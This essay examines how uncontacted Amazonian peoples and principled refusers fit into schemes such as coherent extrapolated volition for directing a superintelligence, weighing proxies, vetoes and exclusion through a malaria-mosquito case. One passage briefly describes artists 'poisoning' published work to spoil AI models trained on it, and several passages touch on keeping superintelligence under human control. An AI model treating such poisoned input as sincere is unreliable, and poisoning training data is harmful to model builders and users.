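# Uncontacted peoples and deliberate refusers in humanity's collective instructions to AI

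## Who cannot be asked, who will not answer, and why does it matter to a superintelligence?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task. Anyone who means to build one has to decide whose wishes it will serve, and some proposals would have it take direction from humanity as a whole. That direction, which might come from votes, deliberation, or a model of what people want, makes up humanity's *collective instructions* to the machine. Engineers do not yet know how to make a superintelligence reliably follow such instructions, but even if they succeed, the question of whose wishes to count will remain.

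Some people fit badly into any scheme for collecting humanity's instructions to AI. Some cannot be asked, and the clearest case is the Indigenous peoples, most of them in the Amazon, who keep no sustained contact with outsiders. Others understand the question and refuse on principle to take part. Governments overlook both groups too, but a government's reach is limited, and a later government can often undo what it did. A superintelligence may be able to reach everyone, and its actions may be impossible to undo.

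### A machine directed by everyone

The most developed version of the idea is *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in a paper of the same name (2004). CEV is the task he would give a superintelligence once its builders had solved the technical problems of controlling it. He starts with a choice between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and decides on box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's *volition*, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

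Extrapolation means doing the same for harder questions, where more than one fact is missing. The machine would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". The third condition covers inner conflict. If a man wants to kill a neighbour out of hatred but also believes that hatred never justifies killing, his volition follows the belief. Under the fourth condition, the machine would model people as they would develop in one another's company, not alone.

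Yudkowsky names three quantities for judging how far to trust such a forecast. *Spread* is unpredictability. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't get one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are today. At long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible.

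The machine would then act only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree, or are "coherent." Strength and clarity count as well as numbers. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and muddled preference among 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 percent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than causing a specific outcome, and spread, muddle and distance weaken a positive wish faster than they weaken a warning. The machine should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop or call a programmer.

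Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, gives a later and plainer account in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. Under CEV, the machine would do whatever most living people would predictably want if they knew what it knew and could consider all the arguments. If nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the machine would prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. Arbital presents CEV as too difficult for a first superhuman system, so builders would start with an AI limited to a particular task and attempt CEV later. The people whose wishes enter the calculation, here called *the count*, are all humans now alive, and the page names uncontacted tribes among them.

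### People whom nobody can ask

*Indigenous peoples in voluntary isolation and initial contact in the Americas* (Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, 2013) defines peoples in voluntary isolation as peoples, or parts of peoples, who keep no sustained contact with the majority population and generally reject contact with anyone outside their own people. The definition includes groups that once had contact and then withdrew. Many of these peoples or their ancestors have met outsiders, usually violently, so "uncontacted" is strictly the wrong word for them and "isolated" is safer.

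Survival International, a charity that campaigns for uncontacted peoples, published the broadest recent survey, *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples*, in 2025. The survey found credible evidence of at least 196 peoples and groups in 10 countries, 124 of them in Brazil. About 95 percent live in the Amazon. The rest live in the dry forests of the Chaco, on India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands, in Indonesia and in West Papua.

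The figure of 196 mixes two units. Brazil lists every separate group, so its isolated Yanomami count as eight. Elsewhere the researchers counted whole peoples, so the Mashco Piro of Peru count as one, although they live in separate groups across an area nearly half the size of Costa Rica. Counting by group everywhere would raise the total, and less certain reports from other places, including Suriname and Papua New Guinea, could bring it to 225. Official bodies are more cautious. *Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados* (Oliveira, 2026) reports that Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, currently has 115 records, of which the state has confirmed 29 and is still studying the rest.

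Counting persons is harder still. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights considers the number impossible to know, but cites calculations of some 200 peoples and approximately 10,000 persons in the Americas, an average of about 50 persons per people. Group sizes vary widely, from about 750 Mashco Piro down to a few survivors. The estimate is more than a decade old, and a census is unlikely to replace it because Funai's field teams look for traces and watch by satellite rather than entering to count people.

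If 10,000 people live in isolation, they are 1 in 800,000 of the world's roughly 8 billion people, or 0.000125 percent. Counting isolated peoples in Asia and the Pacific would probably add little, since the Hongana Manyawa of Indonesia, one of the largest such groups anywhere, have around 500 members living without contact. The share would be 1 in 400,000 if the true total were 20,000, and 1 in 1.6 million if it were 5,000.

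These corrections matter much less than the rule for combining wishes. If the rule adds wishes up, the 10,000 people in isolated groups have almost no influence. Even the minority with strong wishes in Yudkowsky's example, at 10 percent of humanity, is 80,000 times larger. If the rule requires everyone's consent, those 10,000 people could block any decision.

Far more people are merely hard to reach. The United Nations agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimates that 2 billion people are offline, while 6.3 billion, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet. In low-income countries only 32 percent do. A worldwide consultation held over the internet would therefore miss about 200,000 other people for every isolated person. But with money and effort, it could include most of them. By ITU's estimate, 97 percent of humanity lives within range of at least a 3G network,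 and interviewers can visit people who have no signal.

Nobody can consult an isolated people, because asking is itself contact. According to Survival International, disease usually kills more than 80 percent of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. Even without that danger, the no-contact principle would bar outsiders from initiating contact, and the Commission concludes that prior, free and informed consultation with these peoples is not possible.

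Isolated peoples sometimes approach outsiders. In November 2026, around 20 isolated Awá came towards a government post in the Brazilian state of Maranhão. They apparently asked for yams and took them back into the forest, according to ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026). Brazil's Ministry of Indigenous Peoples cautioned that a brief encounter does not necessarily mean a group has given up its isolation. The encounter also didn't reveal what the Awá would want from a superintelligence.

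These peoples know that outsiders exist and avoid them on purpose, as Survival International stresses. But as far as anyone can tell, they have not heard of artificial intelligence, let alone a plan to direct it in the name of all humanity.

### People who will not answer

A *deliberate refuser* has heard of the plan and refuses to take part. They might believe that no machine should have authority over human affairs, or that nobody had the right to put the matter to humanity. Someone who doesn't bother to reply is not a deliberate refuser, and neither is someone who votes against every proposal, since voting no is still taking part. Nobody knows how many refusers there would be, because nobody has yet put the question to the world.

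Yudkowsky's essay considers Fred, who has heard the argument and says he still disagrees. Between humans, Yudkowsky writes, "that settles it", and a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over Fred's own protest should not be believed. People are too unreliable at extrapolating one another's volition, and too fond of interfering for other people's good. But he limits this rule to humans ("Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies") and says that a machine that can look inside Fred's mind calls for different precautions. The passage leaves open whether Fred may refuse to have his volition extrapolated at all.

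That gap matters because CEV, unlike an election, does not depend on anyone's cooperation. An election would leave out both isolated peoples and refusers because neither would return a ballot, but a machine running CEV would model them anyway. This might be a way to include isolated peoples, who cannot be asked, though refusers could fairly object that being modelled is what they refused.

### Proxy, veto or exclusion

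One way to count silent people is through a *proxy*, a person, body or model that states a wish on behalf of someone who has not stated it. A neighbouring people, a government agency or the superintelligence itself might act as proxy for an isolated people. In CEV, the superintelligence is the proxy. Whoever defends a proxy has to explain what qualifies it, what evidence it may use, and how anybody would discover that it had got the person wrong. An isolated people cannot correct a proxy, because they will never see what it has said in their name. Refusers can and probably will, and the defender must then explain why the proxy's version should prevail over theirs.

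A *standing veto*, by contrast, blocks a proposal until the person consents, so silence blocks it indefinitely. Its appeal is that nobody has to guess what anyone wants. But someone must set the veto's scope, since a veto over what happens to a people's own land and bodies (a *scoped veto*) is a far smaller power than a veto over everything the machine does. Someone must also identify the *baseline*, the state of affairs that holds when a proposal fails. People live and die under the baseline too, and there is no reason to presume it is harmless. With refusers, one stubborn person in 8 billion might also be enough to block a proposal.

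*Exclusion* leaves both groups out of the count and lets everyone else decide. Elections routinely treat non-voters this way, usually without scandal. But it is hard to find a reason that excludes only the people it should. If isolated peoples are excluded because they cannot state a view, infants must be excluded too. If the reason is that no message has reached them, it might also exclude many of the 2 billion people offline. A defender of exclusion must also explain what protection the excluded would keep. They might keep a good deal if the people who are counted care what happens to them, but those people could withdraw it.

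### The malaria case

A hypothetical case makes these choices harder. Suppose a superintelligence could release a modified mosquito that would end malaria worldwide. The insects would breed and spread on their own, eventually crossing reserve boundaries into the forests where isolated peoples live, and would probably save lives there too. Nobody would need to enter these peoples' land or speak to them. They might notice only that fewer of their children died of fever.

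Suppose also that nearly everyone who answers the machine's question wants the release. The isolated peoples have said nothing about it, and the forecast's uncertainty matters especially for them, because if the forecast is wrong, they will suffer the consequences with no way to report them. Some refusers would be glad if a human laboratory ended malaria, but they reject this release because they reject anything the machine does, even when it would benefit them.

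A proxy would have to infer whether people who have never heard of the proposal would agree to it. Giving isolated peoples a veto over everything the superintelligence does would block the mosquito release and let malaria persist. A veto limited to their own land and bodies might still block it, since the mosquitoes would fly over that land and bite the people there. Excluding them from the decision would let the release go ahead with the approval of people who mostly live elsewhere. Even leaving them alone would be difficult, because the mosquitoes would reach them even if nobody deliberately sent them there.

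CEV's preference for caution doesn't give a quick answer either. Yudkowsky wants a great deal of agreement before a specific, far-reaching act like the release, but less when the aim is to prevent something, and the release would also prevent an enormous number of deaths. Meanwhile, people keep dying of malaria, most of them in places where someone could have asked them what they wanted.

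## What does the silence of an isolated people tell us?

Isolated peoples have said nothing about a superintelligence, or about a plan to end malaria with modified mosquitoes. A supporter of releasing the mosquitoes might take their silence as consent, and an opponent might take it as refusal. It may also carry no information. These readings are easy to confuse because many isolated peoples have made it clear, often by shooting arrows, that they don't want strangers to come closer, even though they have said nothing about the proposal itself.

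### Silence as consent

Silence sometimes counts as consent. If the chair of a meeting proposes moving the next one to Tuesday, asks for objections and waits, the members who say nothing have agreed. The political philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), set out the conditions for such consent, partly to test the old claim that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. The silent person must know that there is a question and that silence will count as an answer. They must also have a known period in which to object and an easy way to do so, and objecting must not ruin them.

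Silence counts as consent only if all of Simmons's conditions are met, and isolated peoples meet none of them. They do not know that anyone has asked a question, and they know of no deadline for objecting. They can object to a stranger on a path, but they have no way to object to a decision made on another continent. To do so, they would have to approach outsiders, who carry measles and influenza, so objecting could kill them. Better outreach would not solve this, because telling them about the question would itself be contact.

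### Spears, traps and flight

The argument that isolated peoples refuse contact is based on how they respond when outsiders come near. In northern Peru they jam crossed spears into the ground on hunting trails, according to Survival International. In Brazil's Massaco territory they bury hardwood stakes, about 20 centimetres long and sharpened with a rodent's tooth, along the paths an intruder would take. Others flee, and some Awá seem to have given up growing crops so they could move more often and avoid loggers.

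On Great Nicobar Island in the Indian Ocean, the few Shompen who trade with outsiders wait in separate houses afterwards until they are confident they carry no illness. A government team reported in 1990 that the Shompen threw spears when it tried to walk the last 50 metres from those houses to the main camp. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the same archipelago, have resisted contact for at least 140 years. In 1974 an official party left a doll and a pig on their beach. The islanders speared both and shot a filmmaker in the thigh. In 2018 they drove off the American missionary John Allen Chau with arrows, and killed him when he came back.

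Withdrawal after contact is better evidence, because people who withdraw have seen something of what they are giving up. Many Polahi families in Indonesia returned to the Sulawesi rainforest after the government settled them. In Brazil, Tamandua Piripkura made contact in the late 1980s, after massacres of his people, and later returned to the forest. Wamaxuá Awá and his brothers first met outsiders in 2009. He stayed when his brothers went back, although he now thinks their life is better than his. These brothers responded to the same contact in opposite ways, so a whole people may not share a single wish.

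Outsiders can also misread the signs. Karen Duffy, an American missionary, interpreted spears left by the Taromenane of Ecuador as thanks for her gifts. Penti Baihua, a member of the closely related Waorani people, told Survival that his own community never left spears as an invitation. It did have friendly signals, but he would not describe them in case Duffy used them. Isolated people can misjudge visitors too. In 2020 an arrow killed Rieli Franciscato, a Brazilian official who worked to protect Indigenous land, probably because the people who shot him mistook him for an invader.

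*North Sentinel Island and the Right to Be Left Alone*, a commentary on Chau's death in the magazine Sapiens, defends the "no information" reading. It argues that nobody should infer what uncontacted peoples want from how they treat trespassers, and that only communication could settle the matter. As evidence, it cites the gifts that the Sentinelese accepted from government expeditions between the 1960s and the 1990s. But Survival reports that in the same decades they regularly shot at expeditions that came too close. They took the coconuts and kept the visitors at a distance, which is fairly clear evidence that they didn't want visitors, but much weaker evidence of why.

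Some critics object to calling uncontacted peoples' isolation "voluntary" because the word plays down the pressure that drives them to it. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights keeps the word because, in its view, even a survival strategy expresses a people's autonomy and deserves respect. Both could be right. The law generally treats isolation as a refusal of contact, and a refusal made out of fear is still a refusal, but it may not show what the people would choose if the danger were gone.

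### Would they still refuse if they felt safe?

The American anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill think most isolated peoples would not choose isolation if they had full information. In *Protecting isolated tribes*, a 2015 editorial in the journal *Science*, they urged governments to replace "leave them alone" policies with controlled contact. Under their plan, summarised in ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*, medical staff and cultural translators would make the approach, bring enough food and supplies, and stay for at least a year. Walker and Hill expected loggers, miners and drug smugglers to force contact on these groups eventually, and thought prepared contact would do less harm than accidental contact.

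In their editorial, they also thought it unlikely that isolated peoples "would choose isolation if they had full information", meaning if they knew that contact would not lead to massacre and enslavement. Hill was blunter in ASU News' *Should uncontacted peoples remain isolated forever?*: "No groups want to live isolated forever. They do it out of fear." This reasoning resembles coherent extrapolated volition because it infers what people would want if they knew more, in this case that contact would be safe.

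In *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) reported a "unanimous consensus" among people interviewed after contact that fear of extermination and slavery was the main reason for staying isolated. People wanted to trade, particularly for steel machetes and axes. The researchers present this as their own experience, not as a survey result.

The same paper used satellite images to track the villages and gardens of eight isolated groups over 10 to 14 years. Only one group, of about 400 people, was both large and clearly growing. The other seven each had fewer than about 120 people, and the paper judged them critically endangered. It advocated contact, but only where a group was not growing and a government could organise the contact well. If a group refused peaceful contact, the paper recommended stronger protection for its land, which implies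 accepting the refusal.

Critics first attacked the plan for controlled contact. In *Isolated tribes*, a letter to *Science*, Feather (2015) of the rights group Forest Peoples Programme warned that oil companies, loggers and governments would take over any programme of contact because they want the land. Peru had already opened about a third of the reserve meant to protect the Yora people to gas extraction, even though its policy was supposed to leave isolated peoples alone. Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* argues that the contacts Walker and Hill cited as evidence of safety were catastrophic. It also quotes Olímpio Guajajara, whose people share their territory with isolated Awá and who predicted that controlled contact would be "another genocide".

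Critics disputed the claim about wishes just as sharply. Stephen Corry, then director of Survival, argued in Truthout's *Uncontacted Tribes Don't Need the "Protection" of Western Anthropologists* that full information would have to include disease, the theft of land, and the suicides and alcoholism in many communities that outsiders contacted long ago. Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?* (2015) called the idea of informing people before first contact illusory, since they are unfamiliar even with T-shirts, let alone the economy they would be joining. The article also quotes Peru's Indigenous federations, which called it arrogant for outsiders to think they should have the final say on how Indigenous people live. Still, Forest Peoples Programme agreed with Walker and Hill that these peoples have a slim chance of survival unless governments protect them far better.

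Corry identifies a weakness in Walker and Hill's argument. Whether contact will lead to massacre depends partly on what outsiders do afterwards, so nobody can tell an isolated people in advance, as a fact, whether it will. Part of Walker and Hill's "full information" is therefore a promise, which the people hearing it would have good reason to doubt.

Later evidence has somewhat weakened the demographic argument. *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia* (Walker, Flinn and colleagues, 2023) puts the population of the largest known isolated group, in the Brazilian state of Acre, at 500 to 1,000. The area the group clears had grown by about 17 percent a year since 2015, although steel tools may explain some of that growth. The paper reports "tentative empirical support" for no-contact policies but still describes the smaller groups as extremely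 vulnerable. These findings bear on whether a people can survive in isolation, but not on whether it wants to remain isolated or whether outsiders have a duty to help a people in danger.

### How dangerous contact is

If isolated peoples were simply mistaken about the danger, better information might change their minds. If the danger is real, it might not.

*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) compiles records of 117 epidemics in 59 Indigenous societies between 1875 and 2008. Annual death rates ranged from under 1 percent to 97 percent of the population, with a median of 18 percent and a mean of 25 percent. Measles, influenza and malaria accounted for three quarters of the epidemics.

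These figures are lower than the losses of more than 80 percent that Survival reports, but they describe single epidemics, and many societies went through several. Where the records show more than one, the average gap was about seven years. Six epidemics that each killed a quarter of the people would leave 18 percent of the original population, ignoring births in between. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) found that about 75 percent of Indigenous societies in the Brazilian Amazon died out. The vast majority of the surviving societies lost over 80 percent of their people, though most began growing by about 4 percent a year within a decade of peaceful contact.

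Contact has become less deadly. The epidemic study's model gives a death rate of 24 percent a year for contacts in 1963 and predicts 10 percent for 2015. Each recorded epidemic since 2000 killed fewer than 5 percent, but there were only four, and two were hepatitis outbreaks of a kind that rarely kills. The study also leaves out some missionary contacts that killed many people, because nobody documented them well enough.

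Hill reached several groups within weeks of first contact, and Walker and colleagues draw on his experience to argue that round-the-clock medical care and extra food can bring deaths close to zero. Among the Ache of Paraguay, one person died in a band of 25 contacted in 1978. None died in another group of 35, where a missionary family arrived in 1979 and stayed. Missionaries also cared well for the Yora of Peru for up to six months, but after they went on leave, dozens of Yora died within a few weeks.

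Good preparation has also failed to prevent deaths. Sydney Possuelo, a former head of Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, equipped the 1981 contact with the Arara people with doctors, nurses, medicines and a helicopter, and was determined that nobody would die. He recalls in Truthout that "the diseases arrived, the Indians died."

So nearly safe contact seems possible, at least for small groups whose carers stay for years. But an isolated people cannot tell whether strangers will stay that long or leave after six months. Even people who would like to trade and talk have good reason to send strangers away.

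### Testimony after contact

Most of the recently contacted people whose testimony Survival International publishes regret what happened. Wamaxuá Awá says he would tell isolated Awá not to leave the forest if he met them now: "There's nothing in the outside for you." Joro Picanerai, an Ayoreo woman in Paraguay, was a child in 2004 when her group came out of the forest after years of running from ranchers' bulldozers. She fears that her relatives still there will die, but she is ill and does not want them to live as she does now.

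Other people chose contact with outsiders. Karapiru Awá survived a massacre in Brazil in about 1977 and spent roughly a decade alone before he met a farmer in 1988 and chose to go home with him. Officials later reunited him with a son he had believed dead, and he settled in an Awá village. "I feel good here with the other Awá," he told Survival. He had welcomed an end to being alone, but the company he valued was that of his own people. According to ASU News, Hill finds from his interviews that people who meet the outside world peacefully tend to appreciate the medical care, amenities and company.

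In 1973, four Cinta Larga men in Brazil followed an aeroplane to a settlers' town and came home with stories of metal tools and strange, hairy people. A larger party, curious to know more, went to camp across the river from the town. Of its 69 members, 38 died of disease, and the survivors carried the infection back to their village. Walker and Hill expect information to turn refusal into acceptance, but with full information many of this party would presumably have stayed at home.

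Recent cases in which isolated people approached outsiders are no easier to interpret. *Some Isolated Tribes in the Amazon Are Initiating Contact* (Wallace, 2015) describes about 30 people who came out of the forest near Brazil's border with Peru in 2014, sick and exhausted. Through interpreters, they described bloodshed by intruders, and the Brazilian official in charge thought that this violence had "cleared the way for contact". Danger can make contact less than a free choice, just as it can isolation. The Mashco Piro, who began appearing regularly on a Peruvian riverbank around 2012, shouted across the water for machetes and bananas. Peruvian officials doubted that they were fleeing anyone and thought they wanted more goods, but their reasons for coming never became clear from the conversations.

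None of this testimony settles the argument between Hill and his critics. Epidemics killed many of the people who had most reason to regret contact, so their views are missing. Survival International chooses its witnesses as part of a campaign, and Hill's witnesses came from groups he had visited. Above all, the witnesses are judging contact as it happened, often with deaths and the loss of land, so their testimony cannot show how people would judge safe contact.

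### How much a refusal proves

An invented example shows how little a refusal reveals about the wish behind it. Suppose an isolated people either wants no relations with outsiders or wants relations but is afraid, and suppose that before any approach the two are equally likely. A people that wants no relations would refuse an approach with probability 0.95. One that is merely afraid would refuse with probability 0.80, which is also high because contact is dangerous. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that a people which refuses really wants no relations:

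(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54

The refusal has raised the probability that the people want no relations from 50 percent to about 54 percent. Among 1,000 such peoples, 500 who want no relations and 500 who are afraid, 475 of the first group and 400 of the second would refuse. Their refusals would look the same to an outsider.

Ten independent refusals would raise the probability that a people does not want relations to about 85 percent, but refusals by the same people are not independent, because one lasting fear could produce them all. An approach that the people could see was safe would be a more informative test. If a frightened people that wanted relations would refuse such an approach only 30 percent of the time, a single refusal would raise the probability to 76 percent. But nobody knows how to convince an isolated people that an approach is safe without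 making contact first.

The example omits some cases, such as a people divided among themselves, or one that wants to trade but not to live alongside outsiders. It is also not an argument against obeying a refusal. A visitor who finds crossed spears on a path knows that the people who left them want visitors to turn back, and can obey without knowing why.

Isolated peoples' silence about the malaria release, by contrast, is no evidence either way, because they have never heard of it and would be silent whether they would favour it or oppose it. Their refusal of visitors could be indirect evidence, but only if peoples who want no relations with outsiders are more likely to oppose the release. Suppose that 60 percent of those peoples would oppose it, compared with 40 percent of peoples who are only afraid. In the example above, a refused approach would then raise the probability of opposition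 from 50 percent to only 51 percent.

Even that weak link is a guess, because many peoples who avoid outsiders still use outsiders' goods. Most have metal tools, which they trade for with other peoples, take from nearby villages or find abandoned. In Brazil, the Huni Kuin leave tools, pans and bananas for their isolated neighbours in a house built for the purpose. In Peru, some Yine communities keep gardens at the edge of their villages from which the Mashco Piro can take food. This gives some reason to doubt that an isolated people would object to fewer fevers merely because outsiders were the cause. But taking goods does not amount to consenting to the mosquitoes, because these peoples can choose whether to take a tool and could not keep the mosquitoes out.

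## What do deliberate refusers refuse, and is a refusal itself an instruction?

Deliberate refusers, unlike isolated peoples, have heard of the malaria release and said no. Their refusal is evidence of something, but people who refuse to take part in a collective decision can be objecting to different things. Some object only to voting, some deny that they belong to the group deciding, some want nothing to do with AI, and some want nobody to build a superintelligence. A machine that counted them all as no votes would misrepresent most of them.

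### Refusing to vote

Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination with about nine million active members, do not vote in political elections, run for office or salute flags. They believe that God's kingdom is a real government and that they owe it their allegiance, so they stay neutral in the politics of all other governments. They pay taxes and obey the law unless they think doing so would break God's law. In 1943 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette*, that public schools could not force Witnesses' children to salute the flag.

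A Jehovah's Witness who stays home on election day accepts whoever wins. An official would be wrong to record her as voting against every candidate or as content with them all. Her refusal is probably the easiest to respect. The machine would leave her wishes out and apply the result to her as it does to everyone else. But CEV would model her wishes without needing a ballot, and it is not obvious whether a Witness would regard being modelled as a kind of voting.

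### Refusing membership

The US Indian Citizenship Act of 1924 declared every Native American born in the United States a citizen. It made citizens of about 125,000 people and gave them no way to decline. The Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of six nations also known as the Iroquois, objected that they already had a citizenship. Onondaga chiefs wrote to President Coolidge that December asking for the law's repeal. "Our citizenship was in our own nations," the Tuscarora chief Clinton Rickard later recalled. Warren Green, an Onondaga man, argued that the army could not draft him because he was not a citizen, but a federal appeals court rejected his argument in 1941.

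The Mohawk anthropologist Audra Simpson studied such refusals at Kahnawà:ke, a Mohawk community near Montreal, in *Mohawk Interruptus* (2014). Governments usually offer Indigenous peoples recognition, acknowledging their culture and some of their rights. Accepting the offer concedes that the state is entitled to make it. Simpson argues that people at Kahnawà:ke who turn down Canadian and American citizenship withhold this concession, and so question the state's authority as well as their own status. She also applied the idea to her own research, stopping where the people she interviewed would not go further and leaving some of what she knew out of the book.

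Haudenosaunee refusers sometimes wanted the same outcome as their neighbours. In June 1942 a Six Nations delegation went to Washington and declared war on Germany, Italy and Japan in its own name. The delegates shared the American aim of defeating the Axis, but refused to let the United States express it for them.

A count of all humanity resembles the 1924 Act in one respect, because it declares people to be members and then represents them. Although nobody can resign from being human, a person can deny that humanity is a political body with the right to decide things for all its members. Someone who holds this view wants the AI to deal with their nation as a separate party, perhaps by treaty, and even a perfectly accurate model of their wishes would not meet that demand. A nation's refusal also doesn't establish what each of its members wants, since some Haudenosaunee people vote in American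 elections.

### Refusing the technology

Some people already refuse to use AI, or to let others train it on their work. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States about generative AI. Eight never used it, six rarely did and one sometimes did. Many saw their art as something they made with and for a community, and saw generative AI as exploiting workers and cutting their ties to that community. But how often artists used it did not reliably indicate what they thought of it, since one who never used it was neutral about it and another who rarely used it liked it.

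Refusing to supply a model's training data takes more effort than refusing to use the model. Taylor and colleagues describe two tactics from earlier research. In a "data strike", people delete or withhold their work, as some fan-fiction writers did when they took their stories offline. In "data poisoning", they publish material meant to spoil a model trained on it, as some writers did with sexually explicit stories. Unlike a strike, poisoning is an attempt to influence the result. A superintelligence collecting humanity's wishes might encounter both, and it would be a mistake to treat a poisoned answer as sincere.

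The same paper draws on critics who doubt that inclusion is always a benefit. In one of its examples, making facial recognition work better on Black faces may give the state a better tool for harming Black people. Defenders of a universal count usually worry about leaving someone out, but these critics think inclusion itself can harm people.

Other refusals are narrower. For *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 job seekers, some of whom avoided particular AI hiring systems to regain a sense of control. They complained that these systems misrepresented their professional identities. But job seekers in the study also used their own tools to get past automated screening, so avoiding these systems was mostly a tactic, not a refusal of AI on principle. A more accurate system could end a refusal based on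 misrepresentation, but it would give an artist who objects to the extraction of her work no reason to change her mind.

Neither study can show how common such refusals are, because both samples are tiny and non-random. No one asked the participants about a superintelligence, either. An artist who keeps her drawings out of a training set might still be glad to tell a superintelligence to end malaria.

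### Refusing the project

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released the Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It is the best-known public stand against superintelligence, and the campaign group PauseAI now puts the number of signatories above 110,000.

The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and if there is "strong public buy-in". The text is therefore a conditional refusal, whatever individual signatories may think.

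*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects their comments, which differ a good deal, though the three quoted here all set conditions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, talks about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, would forbid its release "until and unless" its developers know that it cannot escape human control.

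The actor Stephen Fry comes closest to refusing outright. He argues that superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, no scientific consensus could satisfy the first condition. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating it immoral and "completely unnecessary", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also calls it completely unnecessary. Proof of safety would not answer that objection. But Moore also objects specifically to machines that nobody knows how to control, and neither man says superintelligence should never be built.

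The condition of public buy-in also makes the Statement different from a refusal to take part. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complains that the companies developing these systems have not asked humanity whether this is acceptable. Someone who makes that complaint wants the public to be asked, while a refuser of the kind that poses a problem for CEV might deny that anyone has the right to ask.

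One critic of the Statement found its condition harder to accept than a flat refusal. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, recounts that the policy writer Dean Ball said he would have kept quiet about a statement that "we shouldn't do this ever". Ball was worried about a ban that would last until someone proved the technology safe, because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would really have stayed quiet. But Ball has noticed a real difference, because "not until" requires somebody to judge when the conditions have been met, whereas "never" only states a value.

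Polls have the same ambiguity. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults in the weeks before the Statement appeared, and its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) classed 64 percent as "not bought in" to superhuman AI under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides that 64 percent into 30 percent who said developers should never build superhuman AI and 34 percent who said developers should build it only after confirming that it was controllable and safe. Fewer people refuse AI that matches human experts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 17 percent would never allow it and 40 percent would halt it until it was proved safe.

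More recent polls show wide unease but measure outright refusal less directly. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters from late September 2026, in which 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That group could include people who would accept it later, or from someone other than a company. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), the objection is to speed, and 8 in 10 want AI kept under human control. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent favour independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

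The best available figure for outright opposition is therefore a year-old estimate of 30 percent of American adults, or roughly 80 million people. This is not an estimate of deliberate refusers, since these people answered a pollster's question and many might be eager to instruct a superintelligence once one existed, even if only to shut down. But if even one in a hundred of them refused to take part, that would be 800,000 people in one country, about 80 times the estimated number of isolated people in the Americas.

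### Obeying "do not count me"

It seems impossible to refuse to instruct a superintelligence that acts on what people tell it. Suppose Ruth, an invented refuser, tells it not to count her. If it complies, it has done something because she asked, so it seems to have taken an instruction from her. If it ignores her to avoid this, it counts her against her will.

Firms that send advertising by post face a smaller version of this problem. If Ruth tells a firm to stop writing to her and it deletes all its data on her, it may buy her address again next year and resume writing. Britain's data protection regulator therefore advises firms to keep just enough information to recognise such people and leave them off mailing lists. Keeping and acting on that record doesn't make Ruth a customer.

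Her request is about what the firm may do with her, not about what she thinks of the goods. In the same way, Ruth's wishes about outcomes can be separate from her wish about whether the machine may use them in deciding. She may want malaria to end and still not want a machine to end it in her name. The Six Nations delegation of 1942 had much the same pair of attitudes to the war.

This distinction resolves most of the puzzle. Ruth does give an instruction, but only about the use of her wishes, and the machine can obey it without recording her as for or against the mosquitoes. Recording her as a "no" would treat a wish about use as a wish about outcomes. A "no" might be right for someone who wants no superintelligence at all, since "switch it off" is an ordinary wish about outcomes, and a count can include it if the person agrees. It would be wrong for the non-voting Witness and could be wrong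 for the artist.

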